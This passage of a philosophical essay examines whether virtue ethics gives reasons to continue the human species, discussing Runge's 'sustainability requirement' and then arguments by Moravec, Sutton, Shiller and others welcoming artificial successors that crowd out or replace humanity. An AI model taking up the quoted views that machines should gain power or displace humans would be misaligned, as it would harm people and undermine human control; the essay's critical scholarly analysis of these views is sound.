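- Parental love gives him reasons like "my daughter will have to eat." That favours the seed bank for as long as she lives, and if she wants children of her own, it favours a world in which they could grow up. His love can easily include grandchildren he hasn't met. It probably doesn't include people forty generations from now, whom he can't picture and who may not be his descendants.

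- Justice gives him reasons like "they never agreed to this risk." Almost anything that could end humanity soon would kill billions of people who had done nothing to deserve it, so a just person has very strong reasons to help prevent it. Justice has much less to say against a slow and voluntary end. If everybody freely chose to have no children, it would be hard to name anyone they had wronged.

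- Gratitude is about what other people have done for us. One of Settegast's examples is "Without her, I would not have been able to do it." The engineer eats bread made from wheat that farmers improved over thousands of years. He can't repay them, but he can look after the seed they left. This is a reason not to waste an inheritance. It is less clearly a reason to make sure that there are heirs, just as a woman who is grateful for her grandmother's house should mend the roof but needn't have a child to leave it to.

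- Care for unfinished work may extend furthest. A lexicographer who has reached the letter M after thirty years wants somebody to get to Z, and a forester plants oaks that won't be ready for a century and a half. Such people have a reason to want successors who understand what they were doing. The reason lasts as long as the work does, but what it favours is that *somebody* able and willing should carry on.

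Together, these considerations give the engineer plenty of reason to spend the winter at the seed bank, unless his wife is ill or someone else could do the job as well. None of them refers to the species. They support one another most strongly when humanity would end soon, because people he knows would die, and they are weakest when the end is distant and painless and everyone has agreed to it.

Could "it would continue the species" ever be a reason of this kind? People do give this reason for helping animals. When a biologist moves kakapo, the flightless parrots of New Zealand, to an island without predators, nobody is puzzled if she explains that it will help the species survive. Someone who says the same about humans usually has something further in mind. If the engineer says he is going "so that people can start again", he is probably thinking of the people. And a father who told his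 daughter that he had her to continue the species would be giving her a poor answer, even if it was true.

The test reading doesn't rule out the continuance of the species as a reason for acting. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that Foot can leave open whether facts about the human life form are sometimes reasons for acting, and Hursthouse can do the same. But it can be the characteristic reason of a virtue only if there is a virtue whose possessor acts on it. We might call this virtue loyalty to humankind. A person with this virtue would want humanity to continue even when no other reason for it to continue remained, as seemed true for the fifty survivors who all preferred to have no children.

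Loyalty to humankind would serve the species end almost by definition. It would probably not harm the other three, as long as loyal people didn't pressure others into having children. But Hursthouse's atheist rejected piety for relying on bad reasons, however well it served the four ends. Someone unmoved by the continuance of humanity can reject loyalty to humankind on the same grounds, and may add that it is only a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

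Hursthouse can't answer him by pointing out that continuance is one of the four ends, because he can accept this, and agree that loyalty serves continuance, without accepting that anyone should act for its sake. To show that he is overlooking a reason to act, she would have to find support elsewhere in her ethical outlook, or argue, as Richard Runge does, from what a description of the human life form must include.

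## The argument that humans must protect their long-term future

In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, Runge (2024) argues that anyone who judges living things as Foot and Hursthouse do is already committed to protecting humanity's distant future. This is a form of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks people now have. Most longtermists argue for this view by adding up the welfare of the enormous number of people who might live later. Runge thinks that sum makes no sense, because he agrees with Geach that a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind. He starts instead from what it takes to describe a life form correctly.

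Runge avoids two shorter routes, extending charity to people who don't yet exist and adding a new virtue such as far-sightedness. He considers new virtues ad hoc, and he doesn't want to remake the old ones, which let people care most about those in front of them. On the philosopher Michael Slote's view, for example, an empathetic person will be more concerned about miners trapped underground now than about preventing future accidents, even if prevention would save more lives. If Runge's argument works, people can keep some of this empathy for people in the present and still have to look after the distant future.

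### Swans that lay one egg

A description of how a kind of animal lives has to cover a complete life cycle, which includes reproduction. Runge infers that the description, taken as a whole, must not imply that the kind will die out. He calls this the sustainability requirement.

Mute swans can't be a species that pairs for life and lays only one egg per pair, even if the swans on a particular lake do this. Each pair would leave at most one offspring, so each generation would be at most half the size of the one before. A thousand swans would become 500, then 250, and after ten generations there would be about one (1,000 divided by 2^10 is 0.98), with no mate.

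The description must also allow for ordinary dangers. Runge imagines frogs that lay two eggs in a lifetime, in ponds where one egg in a thousand survives. Such a frog would leave an average of 0.002 adult offspring. To leave two, she would have to lay about 2,000 eggs, so a correct description of frogs in these ponds would have them laying thousands of eggs.

All this is plausible, but perhaps only because swans have existed for a very long time. An account of their lives on which they would have died out in ten generations must therefore be mistaken. Read this way, the requirement only rules out false descriptions of swans. It doesn't imply that swans should go on existing, which is closer to what Runge needs.

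### The wren and the cats

The Stephens Island wren was a small flightless bird whose last refuge, in the nineteenth century, was an island of less than a square mile. Runge asks what we should say about the wrens if cats arrive. If a single infertile cat kills most or even all of them, they have suffered an accident, like Foot's swift deer that ran into the trap, but their way of life was still a good one for wrens.

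If the cats breed and settle, however, a wren that never meets one is merely lucky. A description of the wren's life would now include the facts that it escapes predators by running fast at night and that its predators run faster and see well in the dark. This description fails the sustainability requirement. Runge concludes that the old standard has lapsed, so we can no longer call a wren good for meeting it. If a few wrens could still fly, flight might become part of a new standard.

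That verdict is hard to accept. A healthy wren seems no worse *as a wren* when cats arrive, only much less likely to survive. Thompson's last wolf was still a wolf, and we could still judge it by how wolves live. But Runge has a reason to insist on his verdict, because if a doomed way of life could still set the standard for wrens, a human way of life that was bound to end humanity could perhaps set the standard for us.

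Which dangers count as ordinary depends on the animal. Wolves are part of a deer's habitat but not an earthworm's, so an earthworm that dies under a wolf's paw has died by accident. Ultraviolet light is part of a bee's habitat but not a bat's. Bees use it to find nectar, so a bee that can't see it has a defect.

### From an asteroid to later generations

Runge would call it an accident, as with the infertile cat, if an asteroid had wiped out humanity a thousand or even a hundred years ago, but not if one did so next year. Humans can live almost anywhere and have few instinctive defences, so they rely on reason to recognise threats and on virtues such as courage to deal with them. We now know that asteroids strike the Earth at long intervals, and we could in principle build something to deflect one. An asteroid is therefore to us what a wolf is to a deer. A society that could have dealt with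 an asteroid but didn't would be dysfunctional, like a beehive in which no bee was disposed to sting.

Someone might reply that people who can reason can also set the sustainability requirement aside. A whole society might agree to maximise the pleasure of those now alive and let the species end with them. Runge answers that people don't change the standard that applies to them by distancing themselves from it. Someone who imagines being one of the inhabitants Kant supposed Saturn to have is still human. This answer is fair, but it leaves open whether the human standard concerns the distant future at all.

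The asteroid would kill people who are alive now, and Runge accepts that protecting them does not amount to longtermism. To extend the argument to later generations, he points to a difference between humans and wrens. Wrens can affect the size and condition of the next generation but have no influence beyond it. Suppose a man in the eighteenth century had arranged for one of his descendants to take cats to Stephens Island. The wrens of his own time would still have been good wrens, because what happened a century later was not part of their lives.

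Humans know that their species has a future and that they can influence it. For example, the Sun will swell into a red giant and destroy the Earth, and people alive now can make it easier or harder for their descendants to leave in time. Runge thinks this brings distant generations into the description of our life cycle. On this view, a way of life that knowingly uses up what those generations will need fails the requirement, just as the swans' single egg does.

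### The Martian grandparents

Runge also imagines rational beings who live deep under the surface of Mars. These Martians have an organ that senses when they have become grandparents and makes them lose control and hunt down their grandchildren, usually successfully. These grandparents have all reproduced, but a species that lived like this would soon die out. The organ is therefore a defect, even though nearly every Martian has it.

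In a minority of Martians the organ doesn't work, and they become killers only if they learn some other way that they have grandchildren. This minority sets the standard for the species. Since keeping the secret saves the children, dishonesty might even be a virtue on Mars.

Runge's argument is the same whether genes or upbringing cause the Martians to kill, and whether they do it themselves or build robots to do it long after they are dead. He also draws no distinction here between killing a later generation and knowingly leaving it without the means to survive. Humans have no gene for such behavior, but they can acquire ways of thinking that permit the same result. His examples are egoistic hedonism, which gives people reasons to put their own immediate pleasure first, and intemperance, which stops them from acting on what they know. He suspects that modern capitalism encourages these traits.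 A good human being cannot have them, however common they become, and the same would be true of empathy if it necessarily made people ignore threats to later generations.

The Martian example is persuasive partly because the Martians murder their grandchildren. Suppose instead that they are affectionate and praise the quiet life so well that their grandchildren all happily decide to have no children. The species would end almost as soon, and its way of life would fail the sustainability requirement for the same reason, yet most people would think the two cases very different. The murderous Martians horrify us because of what they do to their grandchildren, so our reaction is poor evidence that a good life form must continue.

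### A minimal and humanist duty

Runge calls his longtermism minimal because it requires only that there continue to be people. They needn't be numerous, and they needn't have more pleasure than pain. A small group would be enough if it could keep going and its members could live virtuously, even under hard conditions. He calls it humanist because it gives priority to the descendants of the human species, and not to thinking or feeling beings in general. (It is a further question whether artificial successors could count as descendants.)

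A population of swans that replaces itself meets the sustainability requirement, and doubling its size would not make it meet the requirement any better. Runge likewise denies that anyone could increase the amount of goodness in the world the way we could increase the amount of redness by painting trees. If greed ended humanity, the trouble would be that many people had been vicious and that any virtuous ones had lived in a dysfunctional society, not that the pleasures lost outweighed the pleasures gained.

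Unlike many longtermists, therefore, Runge can approve of a woman who gives money to a homeless man even when a charity could do more with it. He argues that nobody becomes compassionate, or stays so, merely by setting up a monthly payment. He also thinks humanity is more likely to last if people have virtues like hers than if everyone calculates. He supports this prediction mainly by appealing to critics of modern rationality such as Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. It could easily be wrong about particular dangers such as asteroids, where a few people calculating carefully might protect humanity better than compassion would, however much of it people had.

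### From a description to a person's reasons

Few philosophers seem to have replied to Runge in print. One could object to his step from descriptions of the species to judgments about individual people. The sustainability requirement limits what a valid description can include, whereas Thompson's rule for natural defect applies only to what the description does include. No valid description may say that humans knowingly let their species end, but it doesn't follow that a valid description says that humans care about the distant future. It might not mention the subject, in which case the woman who cares only about her grandchildren has no defect.

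Runge can answer that a description must include whatever keeps the species going, and so must include some way of dealing with foreseeable dangers. But a society can deal with them without everyone taking part. Drones have no sting, and a hive can defend itself without them. Humans could likewise guard against asteroids if a few hundred astronomers watched the sky and other people paid for the telescopes.

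Riedener (2022) gives a religious argument with a similar structure in *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, suggesting that on Thomas Aquinas's ethics, driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature. In an online version, *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective*, he explains that he is mostly asking what humanity ought to do collectively, not what any individual ought to do. Runge's argument is also more convincing as a claim about what people ought to do collectively. It may show that something is wrong with a society in which nobody would repair the seed bank, but not that the retired engineer in particular has to go.

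A deeper problem with Runge's extension to later generations is that it assumes what he set out to show. Blindness to ultraviolet light is a defect in a bee because bees need nectar. By analogy, ignoring the distant future is a defect in a human only if humans already need there to be distant generations. Knowledge and influence aren't enough to establish that need. People know they can affect whether microbes from Earth reach the moons of Jupiter, but this doesn't make the future of those moons part of the human life cycle.

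Runge could say that descendants are different because reproduction is already part of the life cycle. That is true of children, and probably of grandchildren, whom people often help to bring up. But someone could accept everything in the story of the swans and still doubt that this is true of people living ten thousand years from now.

Runge says that later generations matter to us because preserving their ability to survive is a precondition for living virtuously ourselves, and so for our own flourishing. This would be an odd motive, since an engineer who repaired the cooling plant for the sake of his own flourishing would seem to care more about himself than about anyone who might need the seeds. The claim works better as an explanation of why certain traits are good, which is how the test reading treats Hursthouse's four ends. The virtues would then supply the engineer's reasons for acting.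 But he already had those reasons, and they were weakest when humanity's extinction was distant and painless.

### Dying out without fault

Runge holds that if our own dispositions ended the species, many of us must have been vicious. But like Hursthouse, he doesn't think that virtue guarantees success, so a generation with every virtue could still be the last. An unforeseeable disease might leave everyone infertile, which by his account would be an accident. People might also take every sensible precaution against an asteroid and fail to stop it, as a good deer sometimes loses to a wolf.

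It is harder to say what he should think about people who decide to be the last generation. If an environmental change that nobody caused and nobody could reverse meant that anyone born from now on would live in constant pain, compassionate people might well have no more children. In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks that the longer the species exists, the more likely it is to face circumstances in which it would be better for it to end. He expects our descendants eventually to face a conflict between attachments that favour living on and an impartial duty to end the species.

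Runge has good grounds for excusing the compassionate generation. Even his minimal longtermism requires that later people be able to live virtuously, and pain might make that impossible. He also judges traits by what they lead to under normal conditions, and under normal conditions compassion doesn't make people give up having children. This second point also supports excusing the fifty survivors, who simply prefer not to have children, if their preference comes from ordinary contentment or love of independence, because humanity has always had those traits and survived.

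He also says, without any such qualification, that no form of rationality can be good if it gives people reasons to knowingly permit extinction. Read strictly, this would condemn the compassionate generation, so a looser reading is better. But on that reading, the sustainability requirement applies to people's settled dispositions and can't determine whether a particular decision to let humanity end was wrong. To judge the decision, we would have to know which traits led to it and whether those traits would endanger humanity in ordinary times.

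### The end of the universe

Physicists expect that the stars will eventually burn out and too little usable energy will remain for anything to live. Runge considers whether this "Big Freeze" ruins his argument. If every possible human way of life ends in extinction, and we know it, no description of human life seems to meet the requirement. That would leave no standard by which anyone could be a good or bad human being.

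He replies that the Big Freeze is not part of our habitat, because nothing people do now could help later generations survive it. The death of the Sun is different, since people might be able to escape it. Once a species has "actualized all of its potential to survive", its end comes from outside its way of life, as an accident does.

This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it concedes that a way of life can set a standard even if it cannot last. Wrens that could not fly had also reached the limit of what they could do, so by the same reasoning the cats were an accident, and a healthy wren remained a good one. Runge seems to accept this more sensible view of the wren when he says that updating the description of a habitat loses its point if the species has no potential to adapt.

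The phrase about actualising all potential raises a different kind of problem. Suppose the energy within reach could support a billion people for a million years, or ten million people for a hundred million years. Both give 10^15 years of human life in total, but the smaller population lasts a hundred times as long. If humans must use all their potential to survive, the billion are living wrongly, however just and contented they are. The argument excludes maximising the number of people, but it would then require maximising how long there are people.

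Runge would do better to say that the requirement rules out recklessness about survival without setting a target for how long humanity should last. Most people would probably accept that. But a society that calmly accepts an end in a million years isn't obviously reckless, so he would have to explain why accepting an end in a thousand years is reckless if everybody alive at the time would have agreed to it.

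### Reasons that don't depend on natural goodness

Other philosophers defend humanity's survival without mentioning life forms. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that we should keep humanity going because it has final value, and he rejects the argument that we should do so to create more happy lives. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as a culture or a great work of art may be. Frick holds that to respond properly to something with this kind of value, we have to want it to survive, as someone who loves a language hopes that people will go on speaking it. He makes an exception for things that are brief by nature, such as concerts.

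Frick leaves open how strong these reasons are. His argument also depends on humanity being more like the language than the concert. The language is the more natural comparison, though someone who thinks of human history as a story might be satisfied with a good ending.

Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. Medical researchers and political activists work towards goals that may not be achieved until after their deaths (New Statesman, 2020). Scheffler thinks many ordinary activities would also lose much of their value for us if we learned that nobody would come after us. On his view, each of us has a stake in the existence of future people, whether or not we have children. He adds that some of our reasons to continue the chain of generations don't depend on our attachments.

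In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) observes that Scheffler mostly stresses preserving what people value now. Knutzen would rather stress development, since science has barely started and it would be a pity to stop. Knutzen also argues that justice requires us to have fair institutions if there are people, but gives us no reason to make sure that there are people. This fits the engineer's case, where justice gave little reason to object to a slow and voluntary end.

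Reasons based on projects may not extend very far into the future. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) finds it reasonable to want successors who will think about us and our work, but argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. Some generation has to be the last and see its projects cut short. Handfield replies that whichever generation faces extinction still has a reason to delay it, and that the people born as a result are not worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. Even so, a project that needs successors for three centuries doesn't give anyone a reason to want them for a million years.

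Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, doubts that humanity's existence has any value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He compares extinction with two very long futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and one in which every life falls just short of that. He assumes that people who believe in an additional value, as Frick does, will rank the first future above extinction and the second below it. If we turn the good lives into bad ones one at a time, the future must at some point stop being better than extinction.

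If only welfare counts, the total value reaches zero when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity also has a value of its own, the total should reach zero later. Suppose that each life counts for plus or minus 1 and humanity's own value is 1,000. From an even balance, each further life that changes from good to bad lowers the total by 2, so 500 such changes use up the additional value. Fanciullo objects that nobody could justify 500 over 5 or 5 million. If a single change were enough, the additional value would be trivial, and any larger number looks arbitrary.

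A defender might say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, much as neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo answers that we would still need to know where the range of such futures ends.

The objection seems to prove too much. Nobody can say how many dull evenings would outweigh a friendship, but a friendship can still be worth more than the pleasure of those evenings. Fanciullo has since narrowed his criticism. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he argues that many views avoid the problem if they give humanity additional value only under certain conditions, although he thinks these views still face a challenge.

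This objection doesn't apply to the continuance of the species as Hursthouse understands it. She uses it, alongside freedom from pain, as an end for judging character traits, not as an amount of value to be added to people's welfare. For the same reason, this end can't be used to settle whether a bleak future would be better than none.

Frick's argument could help Hursthouse defend loyalty to humankind, a possible virtue that seemed to lack a good reason behind it. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, a loyal person is responding to that value, and her loyalty could pass both parts of Hursthouse's test. Runge can't easily use this argument, because he denies that anything is good except by the standard of its kind. Hursthouse may be able to, since she doesn't need Geach's claim in its strongest form. But anyone convinced by Frick has a reason to help the seed bank even if continuance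 of the species is not one of the four ends. For anyone unconvinced, the species end counts most clearly against traits that put humanity in danger soon, and most of those already count as unjust.

The species end does specify whose survival matters. Scheffler's medical researcher wants somebody to finish the work, and Knutzen's scientific enterprise might continue among non-human beings. Hursthouse's end is the continuance of the human species, so only members of that species could satisfy it.

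## Which kinds of replacement would end the human species

Some people who welcome artificial successors deny that they want humanity to end. They expect machines to carry humanity on, much as children carry on a family. If they are right, a world of machines could satisfy Hursthouse's end of continuing the species, and she couldn't use that end to object to replacement.

### Who has welcomed successors

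Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines could carry on human culture "without us, and without the genes that built us". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the same book on a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", an outcome Moravec insisted would not be oblivion. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he let readers describe the outcome either as humanity producing a "worthy successor" or as humanity turning itself into something new. He expected robots to do the work and taxes on their companies to pay everyone a pension, so that the "original-model human race" would enjoy a long retirement rather than be massacred.

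Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast that September: there is no consensus about how to run the world and nobody in charge of all of it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton wants people to feel proud of this, and he thinks that change should be voluntary. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

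Sutton's four reasons support a conclusion about who will hold power. They do not show that humans will die out, because a species can be numerous without holding power, as pigeons are in London.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build minds that are conscious and like ours in every other way that matters morally, but without cruelty, ageing and other human failings. He argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we have to sacrifice comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already accept a similar principle about harm, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to later generations. But when our choices affect who will exist, as they do with climate change, we can only choose between a future with more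 well-being and one with less. Shiller therefore sees no good reason to accept the principle about harm but reject the one about benefit.

Shiller argues that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than we do. He concludes that once we can build such creatures, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He says that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether declining would be wrong. He admits that sceptics can treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

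A follower of Geach would object to comparing the lives of different kinds of beings. Some tortoises outlive wolves by a hundred years, but that doesn't make a wolf's life bad for a wolf. Hursthouse judges human beings by how humans live, and a woman who grows old doesn't fall short of that standard. Shiller can fairly answer that pain is bad for whatever feels it, and that most people with arthritis would want to be rid of it. But his argument needs a single scale for comparing whole lives of different kinds, and Hursthouse's theory doesn't supply one.

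The podcast host Daniel Faggella is more selective about what should succeed humanity. His interview series on worthy successors, which includes The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He also discussed kinds of succession to avoid in an interview for the NonZero Newsletter (2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that such ideas are gaining momentum. It cites Faggella as a supporter who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, though his position allows digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

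An essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) attributes the spread of such ideas partly to their appeal to people who build AI or feel sad about becoming obsolete. That may well be why some people find replacement attractive, but Shiller's argument still needs an answer, whatever his motives.

### Four scenarios

Hursthouse's four ends are for judging traits, but one can still ask what each kind of future would take away from human beings.

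| Scenario | Individual survival | Continuance of the species | Enjoyment and freedom from pain | Good functioning of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are killed | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Humans are crowded out | At risk | Lost, unless some humans hold on | Probably damaged | Probably damaged |
| Humans freely stop having children | Kept | Lost | Can be kept | Can be kept, at least until numbers are very low |
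| Humans and successors live side by side | Kept | Kept | Can be kept | Can be kept |

Condemning the first scenario hardly requires appealing to the continuance of the species, since billions of people would be killed. The killers' wisdom and happiness wouldn't excuse them, just as a murderer isn't excused because he enjoys the victim's house more than the victim did.

Machines could crowd out humans without violence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) concludes that if AI displaces humanity, gradual obsolescence is more likely than direct destruction. Moravec described how this could start. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, fewer humans earn wages there, so less money reaches the humans who sell services. At the extreme, robots would fill warehouses with goods that no human could afford. Moravec wanted voters to tax the robot companies, and he thought that protecting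 this income would become the voters' main job. The comfortable retirement he predicted for humans therefore depends on humans keeping political control, but Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to gain power. If both predictions are right, humans would eventually live on whatever the machines chose to leave them.

One couldn't always tell crowding out from a free decision to have no children by birth figures alone, since each generation is smaller than the last in both cases. But a couple who want a baby and can't afford a home because demand for data centres has raised the price of land have not chosen to leave the world to anybody.

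Crowding out might also stop short of extinction. The Futurist (1999) reports Moravec's thought that robots might treat humans like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Shiller makes a similar concession to people who value diversity, and would allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities. If ten thousand people did so and could sustain their population, there would be one of them for every 800,000 people alive today. This would satisfy the species end, which does not require large numbers. Anyone who objects to replacing nearly everyone must therefore appeal to justice or to the other three ends. A reserve run by kind keepers might do well on enjoyment and freedom from pain. But if the keepers made every important decision, it would do badly by Hursthouse's idea that humans live in a way they can see reason to live.

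Shiller recommends the third scenario. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become about 7,600 after twenty generations, or roughly six hundred years, and no one would be left after 33 generations. No one would have to die early or in pain. The fifty survivors of the plague had a good reason to have children if the youngest among them would otherwise grow old with no one to look after them. In this scenario, artificial successors could look after the last humans, and Shiller expects those humans to have the company of their "artificial progeny" as well as of each other. Some might still miss having younger humans around. But this scenario comes closest to satisfying the other ends while the species end fails, so it is the best test of whether the species end adds anything.

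It would also be very hard to bring about without pressure. If 99 per cent of people gave up having children and the other one per cent went on replacing themselves, there would still be 80 million humans. Shiller wouldn't stop them, so his proposal would probably lead to the fourth scenario.

In the fourth scenario, humans keep their place, so the machines are neighbours rather than successors strictly speaking. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports that Sutton, in a 2023 talk, imagined AI agents working peacefully with humans even when their goals differ, with some treated more like citizens than tools. The arrangement could be unjust to either side. Moravec expected humans to keep very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage" and to build them to enjoy it, whereas Sutton thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

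The machines in this scenario could be as clever, numerous and powerful as those in the third, and the species end would still be satisfied as long as there were new generations of humans. So the species end is no reason to object to artificial minds as such, or even to their surpassing us.

### Children of our minds

A defender of replacement may say that the third scenario also has a new generation. Moravec (1999) suggested in *Robot* that we can think of machines that grow from us and share our values as "children of our minds". Shiller recommends that we choose artificial children over natural ones. Sutton says we can look at the machines with horror or regard them as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, and that "it's our choice".

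This is partly right. Parents who adopt a boy are his parents because they bring him up, and they may see more of themselves in him than in their blood relations. But he would belong to the next generation of humans whoever had adopted him, so their upbringing is not what makes him human.

The village indigobird, a small African finch, lays its eggs in the nests of another species, the red-billed firefinch. The firefinches feed the chicks, and the young male indigobirds learn their foster father's song. If the firefinches died out and the indigobirds managed without them, the indigobirds might go on singing firefinch songs for some time. The firefinch would still not have continued as a species, even though something the firefinches taught had outlived them.

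On the usual biological account, a species is a population whose members share ancestors and can breed with one another. A baby conceived in a laboratory belongs to the human species by this test, but a robot doesn't, no matter how much it knows. Foot and Thompson use "species" to mean a life form, which depends less on genes than on how creatures begin, grow, feed themselves and reproduce. One might hope that machines with human values could share our life form without our DNA.

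Sutton's account makes this doubtful. He distinguishes replicators, such as plants, animals and humans, which make new members of their kind without fully understanding them, from designed beings, which somebody constructs and can alter at will. He expects AIs to design other AIs, and counts the shift to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life. If he is right, the machines would come into being quite differently from us, and they could also live differently. Sutton imagines a digital mind that sends a copy of itself to learn about Indonesia and then tries to absorb what the copy has learned. He warns that the mind might take in hidden goals along with the facts and be destroyed by them. Beings like that would need virtues for dealing with their own copies, and might not need the patience that raising a small child takes.

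The two senses lead to the same verdict on these machines, but they can lead to different ones on humans who change. Suppose our descendants altered their genes until they could no longer have children with people like us, but still fell in love, raised families and grew old. The biological species would have ended, but the human life form arguably would not have. Hursthouse doesn't say which sense matters here. Since she judges creatures by how they live, the life-form sense seems the better choice.

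Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. If it worked and everyone did it, every individual might survive even though the human species ended.

Shiller points out that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections they liked, including death, gambling problems and bad luck in love, so they could also give them childhoods, ageing bodies and families. The more these creatures lived as humans do, the stronger the claim that they continued the human life form. But Shiller wants to replace us because the new creatures would have much better lives, and he traces many of our troubles to the bodies and minds we inherited. Giving the creatures those same bodies and minds would make them more like us but leave us less reason to step aside. He could look for something in between, since people who never got cancer would obviously still be human, but it is harder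 to believe this of creatures that never age, eat or have parents.

### What people mean by "humanity"

Defenders of replacement sometimes avoid these problems by defining "humanity" more widely. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns collects examples in *‘Humanity’*. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Toby Ord says that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. On either definition, suitable machines would continue humanity even if no human beings were left. But this only changes what the word "humanity" covers, and the human species would still have ended.

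Finneron-Burns argues that people use the word "humanity" for more than the living members of *Homo sapiens*. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In a second case, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and in a third, everyone leads a wretched life. Humans exist in all three cases, yet she thinks humanity has ended in each. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, humanity would also end if machines took our place, even if they could do everything we do.

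Hursthouse would agree about the machines, but she doesn't need one word to cover so much. If everyone were wretched, she could say that the species continued but that the third end, enjoyment and freedom from pain, had not been achieved. The victims of the virus would still be human beings, though with a terrible defect, just as a wolf that can't hunt is still a wolf. This description seems better because it explains why a doctor should try to cure them.

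In a case that Finneron-Burns takes from Frick, each generation of humans starts from scratch, with no knowledge of earlier ones. Frick thinks that the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Replacement by cultured machines is the reverse, because the machines would still read our books after the species was gone. Their existence wouldn't fulfill the end of continuing the species, though it may fulfill other things that people reasonably care about.

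In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher appeals to some of these when he argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. The lexicographer who has reached M should be pleased if a machine finishes the dictionary. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are more cautious, and suggest humanoid robots as a way to pass on what is valuable in humans if we go extinct. Someone could want such heirs and still do everything possible to keep humanity alive, just as a person can make a will without wanting to die.

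It is unclear how most philosophers judge replacement. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited students and professors to take an anonymous survey of roughly 50 questions. Most dealt with extinction that leaves no successors, but some dealt with *Homo sapiens* becoming a new species. Nobody seems to have published the results, and they might be hard to interpret. One reader pointed out that people who agree that a world without humanity would be good might mean good in itself or only better than a world with humans.

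A defender of successors can best reply by admitting that the human species would end and asking why that matters if everything people value about it carries on. Bostrom holds that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Finneron-Burns answers, drawing on Bernard Williams, that who writes the symphonies can matter *to us* because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it doesn't matter to the universe. *Why I am not a successionist* similarly opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their own families, while accepting that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans.

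Kinship explains why many people would feel the loss, but feelings of kinship can change. A man who has brought up an artificial daughter may feel closer to her than to any human stranger. If human extinction were bad only because people minded it, it would become less bad as more people came to feel as he does, and in Shiller's scenario perhaps nobody would mind. Continuance of the species, as an end, doesn't vary with people's feelings. However much the man loves his daughter, she is not a new member of the human species. He can accept this and still be content for her kind to take humanity's place.

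## Whether welcoming replacement is a defect of will or practical reason

The father who would gladly leave the world to his artificial daughter's kind may be patient, honest and good company. Hursthouse's test of character traits seems to convict him anyway, in four steps:

1. A virtue must not be inimical to any of the four ends, one of which is the continuance of the species.
2. A settled readiness to see humanity replaced is inimical to that end.
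3. So this readiness is not a virtue.
4. So a person who has it has a defect, either in what he wants or in how he judges what there is reason to do.

The first premise is the weaker form of Hursthouse's own test, so she can hardly reject it. Whether the second is true depends on what future the father would accept. His attitude threatens the species if he would be content with a world without humans, even if he never acts on it, but not if he only looks forward to humans and machines living side by side. Similarly, a night watchman who doesn't care whether the warehouse burns down endangers it, even if he would never start a fire.

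This readiness seems harmful to continuance wherever replacement is a real possibility, and it is not a virtue. Someone might object that Hursthouse judges traits by how they work in ordinary human life, and that this readiness was harmless for nearly all of human history because there was nobody to hand the world over to. But what is ordinary can change. On Runge's account, asteroids became part of human life once people could do something about them, and the same would be true of successors once people could build them.

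It doesn't follow that the father has a defect, because a trait can fail Hursthouse's test for virtues without being a vice. A passion for climbing cliffs without a rope works against individual survival, and extreme shyness works against enjoyment, but neither makes someone a bad human being. A vice usually involves acting for bad reasons or being unmoved by good ones. A callous man, for example, sees that somebody is in pain and isn't moved. To show that the father has a vice, Hursthouse would have to identify what he sees and isn't moved by.

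It is also unclear whether someone who welcomes replacement has a trait at all. A student who reads Shiller and agrees with him has formed an opinion, which she may soon drop. By the rule Hursthouse gave Hooker, the opinion is not itself a virtue or a vice, so we have to judge it, like a practice, through the traits it expresses. In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals* (2006), Hursthouse adds that the same practice can express different traits. Giving up meat for one's health may show temperance, but doing so because it is fashionable shows folly. So we need to ask what a person does and feels about replacement, and why.

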